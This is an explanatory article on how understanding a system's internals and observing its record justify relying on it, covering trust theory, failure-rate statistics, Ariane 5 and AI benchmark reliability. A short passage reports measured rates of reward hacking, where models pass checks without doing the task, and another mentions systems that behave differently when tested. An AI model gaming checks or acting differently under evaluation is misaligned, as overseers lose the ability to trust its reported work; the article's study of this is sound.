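# Whitebox and Blackbox Judgements of Trustworthiness: How Understanding a System and Predicting Its Behaviour Justify Relying on It

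## Two grounds for relying on a system

Whitebox and blackbox judgements of trustworthiness are two ways of deciding whether to rely on a system. A whitebox judgement rests on understanding the internal workings that produce the system's behaviour, while a blackbox judgement rests only on what goes into the system and what comes out. For example, drivers cross a newly opened bridge, which has hardly any record of its own, because engineers have calculated what load it will bear from the strength of the steel and the geometry of the span. Patients take a new drug mainly because researchers compared a large group of people who took it with another group who took a placebo. Doctors prescribe some drugs even though nobody can yet fully explain how they act on the body.

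Most cases involve both kinds of evidence. Engineers also test a finished bridge by parking loaded lorries on it, and pharmacologists usually know something about a drug's chemistry. But the two kinds of evidence support different inferences and can mislead in different ways. This difference is important for artificial intelligence (AI), where developers can observe a system's behaviour for as long as they are willing to pay for it but know rather little about what causes that behaviour.

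### Reliance, trust and surprise

Relying on a system means acting on the expectation that it will do what is needed, and bearing the consequences if it does not. Reliance does not require certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, Carolyn McLeod reports Richard Holton's view that a person who relies on an event need only plan on it happening. For example, a commuter can plan on the 8.15 train while having doubts about it.

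Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, such as goodwill, moral commitment or an interest in keeping up the relationship, but they disagree about which. Annette Baier located the difference in how people react to failure. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied, as on an alarm clock, can feel only disappointment. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, apply this distinction to AI and treat the grounds for reliance and the extra factor as separate problems. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the word "trust" for AI models because people attribute intentions to them. The choice of word makes little difference to the question of evidence, because the same facts bear on whether a model will do what a user needs, whether or not the user could properly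 feel betrayed by it.

Research on how people work with autopilots and similar machinery distinguishes trust from reliance differently. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

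Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, and people can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call the first case misuse and the second disuse. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) use the term "appropriate reliance" for avoiding both errors.

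A surprise is an observed behaviour to which the judge had given a low probability, so a predicted failure is not a surprise. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who expects his word processor to handle simple documents well and to crash when a document gets long. Because he knows when it will crash, he can keep using it for letters. An unexpected success is also a surprise, since it shows that the judge was mistaken about the system in some way.

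### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in an AI model is always trust that it will keep to a contract, meaning some explicit or implicit behaviour the user expects of it, such as not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if someone changed the model's ability to maintain the contract.

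A user's trust in a model is unwarranted if it is based only on a polished interface, because the user would trust a much worse model with the same interface just as much. The user may well still be right about the model, since well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether trust depends on the model itself. Researchers measure users' trust, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

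The causal definition of warrant is stricter than the ordinary notion of having good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi's example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, shows that trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Patients who assumed that a practising psychiatrist had been to medical school were not irrational. The causal definition also requires that the evidence would have looked different had the system been worse. This requirement applies equally to whitebox and blackbox judgements, so an explanation that would read the same for a broken model gives no warrant, and neither does a test that every model passes.

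Jacovi and colleagues divide warranted trust by its cause. Some patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for each recommendation, and others trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The first kind of trust is intrinsic, because it comes from the observable reasoning process. It requires that the user comprehend the model's true reasoning process and that this process match the user's prior ideas of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree (a model that consists of a short series of questions) for a specialist problem and still gain no intrinsic trust, because they don't know which branches a specialist would approve of. However, a prior idea as modest as "the number of commas in a text should not affect the decision" is enough.

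Trust in the doctor with the good record is extrinsic because it comes from observed behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. Both the model and the evaluation must be trustworthy, which for the evaluation means that its cases resemble those in which the user will later depend on the model. The evidence can come from test sets, records of the model in use, or, by proxy, an expert's opinion.

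Intrinsic and extrinsic trust are similar to whitebox and blackbox judgement, but not identical. A whitebox judgement does not require the system's reasoning to match anyone's idea of good reasoning. An engineer who understands a system's mechanism can predict its behaviour, and rely on it where the prediction is favourable, even if no human would ever use that mechanism. Understanding a system can also justify not relying on it. Visser and colleagues criticise research on explainable AI for concentrating on getting people to trust correct outputs and neglecting to use explanations to expose wrong ones.

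The other difference concerns expert opinion. Jacovi and colleagues class trust based on it as extrinsic, whether the expert examined the model's reasoning or its behaviour. But if the expert studied the internals, the expert's judgement is a whitebox one, and the user who accepts it relies on that judgement and on the expert's competence and honesty. Hardly any drivers have seen the calculations for the bridge, so their trust in it is extrinsic, although the grounds for that trust are whitebox.

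Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction. Durán and Pozzi contrast two ways to justify belief in a system's outputs. One is transparency, which means revealing how the system works. The other is computational reliabilism, which means accepting that the algorithm is opaque and looking for indicators of reliability, such as technical robustness and fit with established scientific practice. Shen (2022), however, argues in *Trust in AI* that interaction with the black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

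### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See use an older scheme with three parts. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability and predictability. Process is how it operates, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it within its intended range.

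Performance corresponds to the evidence for a blackbox judgement. Most published evaluation relies on such evidence, at least in language technology. *From Interpretability to Control (2026)* reviewed six years of papers from the TrustNLP workshop and found that auditing outputs was the main method in every edition. It concluded that these audits systematically underestimate behaviours latent in the models.

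Process corresponds to whitebox evidence, except when an operator infers the process from performance. Lee and See allow for this inference, much as people infer a colleague's integrity from consistent conduct. An operator who has never looked inside a controller but has formed a theory of how it works from its behaviour holds a belief about process on blackbox evidence. Whether a judgement is whitebox or blackbox depends on where the evidence came from, not on what the belief is about.

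A designer's purpose for a system is a fact about the system's history, and it fits neither the whitebox nor the blackbox ground for reliance. It matters mostly because it indicates the conditions for which someone built and tested the system. By itself it is weak evidence, since designers do not always achieve what they intend.

Lee and See also describe inferences between the three bases. Observed performance can support conclusions about the mechanism, and understanding the mechanism supports estimates of performance. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can be fragile when it rests on one. This claim is about people's attitudes, and a stable attitude may not be justified. Researchers still find the scheme useful. *A-SAW (2026)* uses it to explain why trust in an AI workflow for designing software architecture was not high even though the measured quality was close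 to the maximum. *Assistant or Actor? (2026)* starts from the same scheme to study students who delegated tasks to an AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf. When such an agent sends an email, the user has to judge whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent anything at all.

### Access to the internals and understanding of them

For most engineered things, someone who can look inside can also find out how they work, but being able to look inside a neural network does not guarantee this.

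An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set how strongly each element affects the elements it feeds into. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for one input. The weights are set by training rather than written by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on examples and scores the results. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would improve the score fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in that direction, and the cycle repeats until the score stops improving.

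A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The model's internals are its code, weights and activations. Its input is the prompt, and its output is all the text it produces, including any reasoning it writes before answering.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, argued that such networks are white boxes because people have full read-write access to their internals. Belrose contrasted them with human brains, where electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons, and parents and teachers can use only rewards, punishments and role models, whereas gradient descent acts directly on every weight of a network. Belrose also argued that training would almost surely weaken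 a secret hostile plan inside a network, because the plan would not improve the network's score.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied to a later essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope. Byrnes wished that everyone would drop the terms "white box" and "black box", because different fields use them differently. In software testing, for instance, a white-box test is one that the tester designs with the source code in view. Byrnes instead offered two statements that both sides could accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse. The second is that if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana", whereas if an aeroplane tends to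 pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly.

Both statements can be true, so the dispute was largely about what "white box" means. Belrose uses the term to mean that one can access and modify a system's internals. A whitebox judgement of trustworthiness also requires understanding those internals well enough to predict behaviour from them. For example, a developer who retrains a network to remove a fault changes its internals directly. But if the only evidence of success is that the fault no longer appears in tests, the developer is making a blackbox judgement, because their confidence rests on the network's behaviour.

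Durán and Pozzi point out that no person could halt a deep neural network in mid-computation and give a full account of its state, even though each number can be read. They also set out Kathleen Creel's three levels of transparency: functional (how the algorithm works as a whole), structural (how the code implements it) and run (what happened in a particular execution). A network's developer can read its code and record every activation in a run, and may still lack the functional knowledge to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. Understanding also comes in degrees. A researcher may know how a network carries out one task and nothing about how it carries out the rest, and the whitebox judgement then covers only that task.

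### What a judgement has to specify

To be usable, a judgement that a system is trustworthy has to specify the expected behaviour, the range of conditions in which it is expected, and the degree of confidence. Without these details, "this system is trustworthy" is too vague a claim for any evidence to support.

A judgement of trustworthiness predicts that a system will uphold a particular contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Evidence that a model diagnoses accurately is not evidence that it keeps patients' records private. Predictions also differ in form. A drug trial yields a frequency, such as a rash in three of every hundred patients, while a calculation for a bridge yields a claim that it will hold every lorry under a certain weight.

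An average can mislead when a system's reliability varies across conditions. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals a pattern in its errors. In credit scoring, for example, the model might be right more often for some sections of the population than for others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now rely on it for some applicants and ignore it for the rest. A blackbox test could have found the same pattern if someone had thought to split the results by those groups. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for this property of trust. Trust is functionally specific when it attaches to particular functions or modes of a machine, and temporally specific when it follows changes in the machine's capability as the situation changes.

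Confidence in a blackbox judgement depends on how many uses the judge has observed and how those uses came about. Statistical methods can turn the number of uses into an upper limit on the failure rate, which is the probability that a single use ends in the kind of failure in question. Confidence in a whitebox judgement depends on whether the account of how the system works is correct and includes everything that matters. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the strength of the steel will misjudge every bridge built from it, however careful the rest of the calculation is.

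## What a record without surprises supports

A clean record sets an upper limit on how often a system fails. If users expect a system to work every time, any failure is a surprise, so a clean record is one without failures. If every use has the same probability θ of failing, whatever happened in earlier uses, then n uses in a row are clean with probability (1 − θ)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, ten uses in a row are clean about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37% of the time, and a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts.

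Someone who has seen a thousand clean uses therefore has good reason to reject a failure rate of 1%. Statisticians commonly reject every rate that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is an upper bound at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so the bound is about 3/n.

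The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 clean tasks and 0.03% after 10,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many clean tasks. It is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate might be 0.29% or zero, and the record is consistent with both. If the true rate is 0.3%, someone who uses the system for another 1,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

### Predicting the next uses

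As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a distribution expressing what the judge believed about the failure rate before the test) and updates it with the results.

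The simplest prior is uniform, so that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the outset. Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior by the probability of the record, (1 − θ)^n, and rescales the product so that its total is 1. This gives the density (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n, which piles up near zero as n grows. The chance of m further clean uses at any particular failure rate is (1 − θ)^m. Averaging that chance over the density gives

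(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next one is clean is 99.9%. The chance that the next hundred are all clean is 91%, falling to about 50% for the next thousand and 9% for the next ten thousand. A clean record of any length therefore has about even odds of lasting as long again. This 50% is higher than the 5% above because the 5% assumes the highest failure rate that the record leaves open, while the 50% averages over all such rates, most of which are lower.

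*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same result for systems that run continuously. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀.

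A uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it gives an untested system an even chance of failing more than half the time, and hardly anyone tests software they think is that bad. A more optimistic prior gives better odds, but the extra confidence comes from the prior rather than the record, so it needs its own support. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who requires a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues add that with few or no observed failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior, so a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic without anyone noticing.

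A developer's good reputation gives only limited support for relying on its next product. If a company's development method has produced ten satisfactory products out of ten, the same formula with m = 1 gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being satisfactory. That is reassuring for a word processor but not for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

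### Surviving a lifetime of use

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how often people will use the system. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) calculated the probability that each of three systems would never fail during its service life. This probability is (1 − θ)^T, where θ is the probability of failure per use and T is the number of uses in a lifetime. A use is one emergency for a nuclear protection system, one flight for an airliner and one trip for a car.

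| System | Uses in a lifetime | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant protection system (30 years, 2 demands a year) | 60 | 94% | 99.994% | 99.9994% | over 99.9999% |
| Flight-critical system in an airliner (400 aircraft, 300 flights a year, 30 years) | 3.6 million | about 0 | 2.7% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a car (1 million cars, 300 trips a year, 10 years) | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

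The protection system's failure rate does not have to be extremely low, because the system is rarely needed. Handling about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would establish, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Running that many tests is practical for many such systems.

The airliner is a much harder case. US aviation rules require that catastrophic equipment failures not be expected during the entire life of all aircraft of a type. If "not expected" means a probability below 10%, as Bertolino and Strigini suggest, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 34 million flights. By the 3/n rule, establishing this takes about 100 million failure-free flights, or 28 times as many as the whole fleet will ever make. The Bayesian formula with a uniform prior requires less, but nine times the fleet's lifetime is also impossible. Both calculations depend on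 the ratio of the observed record to the future use it has to cover.

For such systems, Bertolino and Strigini propose estimating the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, since that probability does not shrink as uses accumulate. They still recommend realistic testing, because even a test too short to show that a system is highly reliable can expose a very unreliable one. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it. The Space Shuttle's first software had a bug that would cause a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in a hundred, so a few hundred test start-ups would probably have revealed it.

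### Failure rates near one in a billion

The best-known numerical requirement in this field is that a civil aircraft should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Each aircraft has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

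Their even-odds result means that an observer without prior beliefs who wants a median time to failure of a billion hours has to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy on a test bench would take over a million years to fail. Ten copies would take 114,000 years to produce one failure, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years. Budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

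Engineers usually test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, and they can use statistical models to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli examined whether this approach shortens the testing required. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

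This is because frequent faults appear early and rare ones late. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one takes a very long time and hardly improves the system.

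These arguments do not set one numerical limit for all software. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could demonstrate even a one-in-a-billion failure probability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that others had attributed to them. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the remaining doubt shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers detects every wrong one. Requirements had also risen, from a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant to 1 in a billion for that of a proposed newer British reactor.

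According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations require that the clean uses are a fair sample of later ones, that they are drawn independently, and that the system does not change. If the test cases are easier than real use, the bound applies only to easy cases. The other two conditions often fail in practice, even when the tests are well chosen.

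A safety record is harder to rely on when the system keeps changing, as self-driving cars do. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so it would take about 275 million miles without a death to establish, at 95% confidence, that a self-driving car is no worse. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. But manufacturers update their cars during testing, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation if a simple, separate safety system catches most of the errors of the part that keeps changing. Otherwise, one needs a further argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, because the old version's road record doesn't establish that.

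Independence fails when failures come in clusters. A car that misjudges one mile in a sudden storm will probably misjudge the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this with one additional number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals θ, each use is independent of the one before it. If λ is larger, failures cluster. The chance of n clean uses becomes

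(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ)]^(n − 1).

If failures at the same 0.3% rate come in bursts that last ten uses on average (λ = 0.9), the chance of 1,000 clean uses rises from 5% to 74%, so the clean record is hardly any evidence against that rate. The 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 2.9%. In effect, the thousand uses contain only about a hundred separate opportunities for a burst to begin. In the extreme case of λ = 1, every use has the same outcome as the first, so a thousand clean uses provide exactly as much evidence as one. Something close to this can happen when a user sends a language model a thousand requests that differ only in a name and a date.

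An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao study an assessor who only suspects that it is high. They use a conservative form of Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with them. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every clean test raises their confidence. If they doubt it, their confidence rises at first and then falls as clean tests accumulate.

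A long record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, because a system with a small, real failure rate should fail at some point. When it does not, it becomes more likely that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the checking program misses failures. For the same reason, a few isolated failures can sometimes leave the assessor more confident in the end than none at all. Confidence does not decline if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, but it then levels off short of certainty.

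The practical importance of this result depends on how much prior doubt is reasonable, and the method deliberately assumes the worst about anything the assessor doesn't specify. Still, the result shows that more testing cannot always make up for doubts about the test itself.

### Relying on a system that fails

So far every failure has counted as a surprise, but users can foresee some failures and work around them, as Robert Hoffman does with his word processor. A system that fails more often can then be the better choice. Suppose an accounts department has 1,000 invoices to process and can choose between two programs. The first fails on the 200 handwritten invoices and gets the other 800 right. The second fails on only about 20, but with no pattern that anyone can see. With the first program, the department can give the handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the program. With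 the second, it has to check all 1,000 invoices to find the errors.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this view from safety engineering, where engineers prefer foreseeable failures to rarer ones that come without warning. They distinguish predictability from consistency (doing the same thing when run again), robustness (coping with altered conditions) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). They also note that the need for each depends on how the agent is supervised. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

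The statistics of clean records also apply to predictable failure, except that the judge counts surprises instead of failures. If the department has predicted success on 800 typed invoices and all of them turn out right, the rate of surprises on typed invoices is below 3/800, or about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Expected failures on handwritten invoices do not count against this record. But the department has to adopt its rule before it sees the results, since anyone can write a rule that fits failures that have already happened.

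### Measuring surprise

Counting surprises requires a cut-off for what counts as a low probability. The logarithmic score is a finer measure. It gives each outcome that occurs a score of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the judge assigned to it. An outcome assigned 50% scores 1 bit, and one assigned 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits. A judge with a uniform prior who has seen 1,000 clean uses assigns a probability of 1 in 1,002 to a failure on the next use, so that failure would score about 10 bits.

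A judge is well calibrated if, for example, the things to which they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its actual success rate. They measure discrimination separately, as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had received the higher confidence. They also use the Brier score, which reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

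Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, succeeds on eight and fails on two. One judge gave every task an 80% chance of success. An overconfident judge gave every task 99%. An informed judge recognised the difficult tasks and gave 95% to the eight that succeeded and 10% to the two that failed. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Judge | Average log score | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
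|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.72 bits | 0.16 | 0 points |
| 99% for every task | 1.34 bits | 0.196 | 19 points |
| 95% or 10%, by task | 0.09 bits | 0.004 | 6 points |

The judge who said 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help a user decide which tasks to hand over. The informed judge is slightly too cautious and therefore less well calibrated, but a user would prefer this judge's forecasts. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of whether someone understands where a system fails.

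The log score and the Brier score also penalise confident mistakes differently. If a judge gives a task a 99% chance of success and it fails, the log penalty is 6.6 bits and the Brier penalty is 0.980. A forecast of 99.99% doubles the log penalty to 13.3 bits but barely changes the Brier penalty, which becomes 0.9998. The log score suits rare and serious failures better, because the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure is what matters there.

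### How consistent and predictable current models are

The leading AI models now solve research problems in mathematics, but they still sometimes make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes with 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

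Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that gets each attempt right with an independent probability of 97% gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The top five models solved every family of questions at least once, so their failures had no obvious boundary like the one between typed and handwritten invoices. The best clue to where failures occur is the type of input, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

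These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. *HumanSightBench* (2026) still found a wide gap between models and people in vision, using a larger set of 2,876 questions that people can solve. The best of eight models reached 65.6%, even with three tries at each question. A user therefore cannot assume that a model will manage whatever a person finds easy, at least with pictures.

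Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and measured consistency on each as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many were sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

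The results for predictability were mixed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. But they got better at telling their successes from their failures only in customer service, and some of the newest models got worse at it on GAIA. An agent can thus report quite accurately that it succeeds about 80% of the time but have little idea which tasks it failed, like the judge who said 80% for every task.

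Some of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks in the original version. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and says so looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, predictability rose for almost all the agents. The remaining 26 tasks are a small sample, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The method may remain useful after these results are out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the same measures for agents in finance, and advises firms to set a minimum for each one before testing and not to merge them into a single score.

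Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the task that the check is supposed to verify. The security company Gray Swan measured how often the newest models do this in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all the models tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan warns that agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If the 0.8% held for each opportunity independently, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. The chance in ordinary work could be different if that work encourages cheating more or less than these scenarios do.

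Reliance usually depends on what the user can foresee, but there is less research on this than on models' own confidence. The most encouraging result is from *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models and people to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models' ratings of their confidence and of each question's difficulty and feasibility were poor predictors of whether their answers would be right. People's ratings of difficulty and feasibility were much better predictors, as the models did worse on questions that people considered harder or less feasible to predict. Human judgement can therefore help predict where a model will fail, at least on questions that are hard for both people and models. The mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, are on questions that look easy.

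A user may also foresee that a type of question is risky without noticing that a particular answer is wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and the presence of citations strongly shaped how people evaluated a model's answers and could keep them from noticing factual errors. Unnoticed errors do not enter the record as surprises, so a user who has checked a thousand answers by how convincing they sound may have a clean record and still know very little about the model's failure rate.

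## When a clean record stops being evidence

Even if someone has checked every result correctly, a clean record supports conclusions only about uses like the ones it covers. Conditions may change, a fault may appear only on rare inputs, or the developer may update the system. The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

### Changed conditions

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

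The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, controllers could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

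The alignment software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. If the number exceeded the limit, the computer shut down. Ariane 4 gained too little horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds for this to happen, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast. The backup computer shut down first. The active one ran identical software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

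For this fault, the failure rate was zero on Ariane 4's trajectory and 100% on Ariane 5's. A thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have lowered the 3/n bound but given no evidence about the new rocket. Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for the new trajectory. Nobody ran that test because the unit's specification did not include the trajectory. The simulations of complete flights used a software stand-in for the unit. The Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

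The engineers had also examined the code and found seven variables whose conversion could cause such an error. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

Most changes of conditions are less drastic, and their effect is harder to judge. Bertolino and Strigini call this the main problem with statistical testing, because an estimate is only as good as the match between test inputs and those in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this match matters for ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write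 the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real traffic after the new model's release.

With recent ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, so older conversations made the forecasts worse but not useless. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures but a poor basis for estimating how often they will occur. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, prompts that OpenAI had selected because they provoked misbehaviour in the past predicted the direction of change in only 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the simulation.

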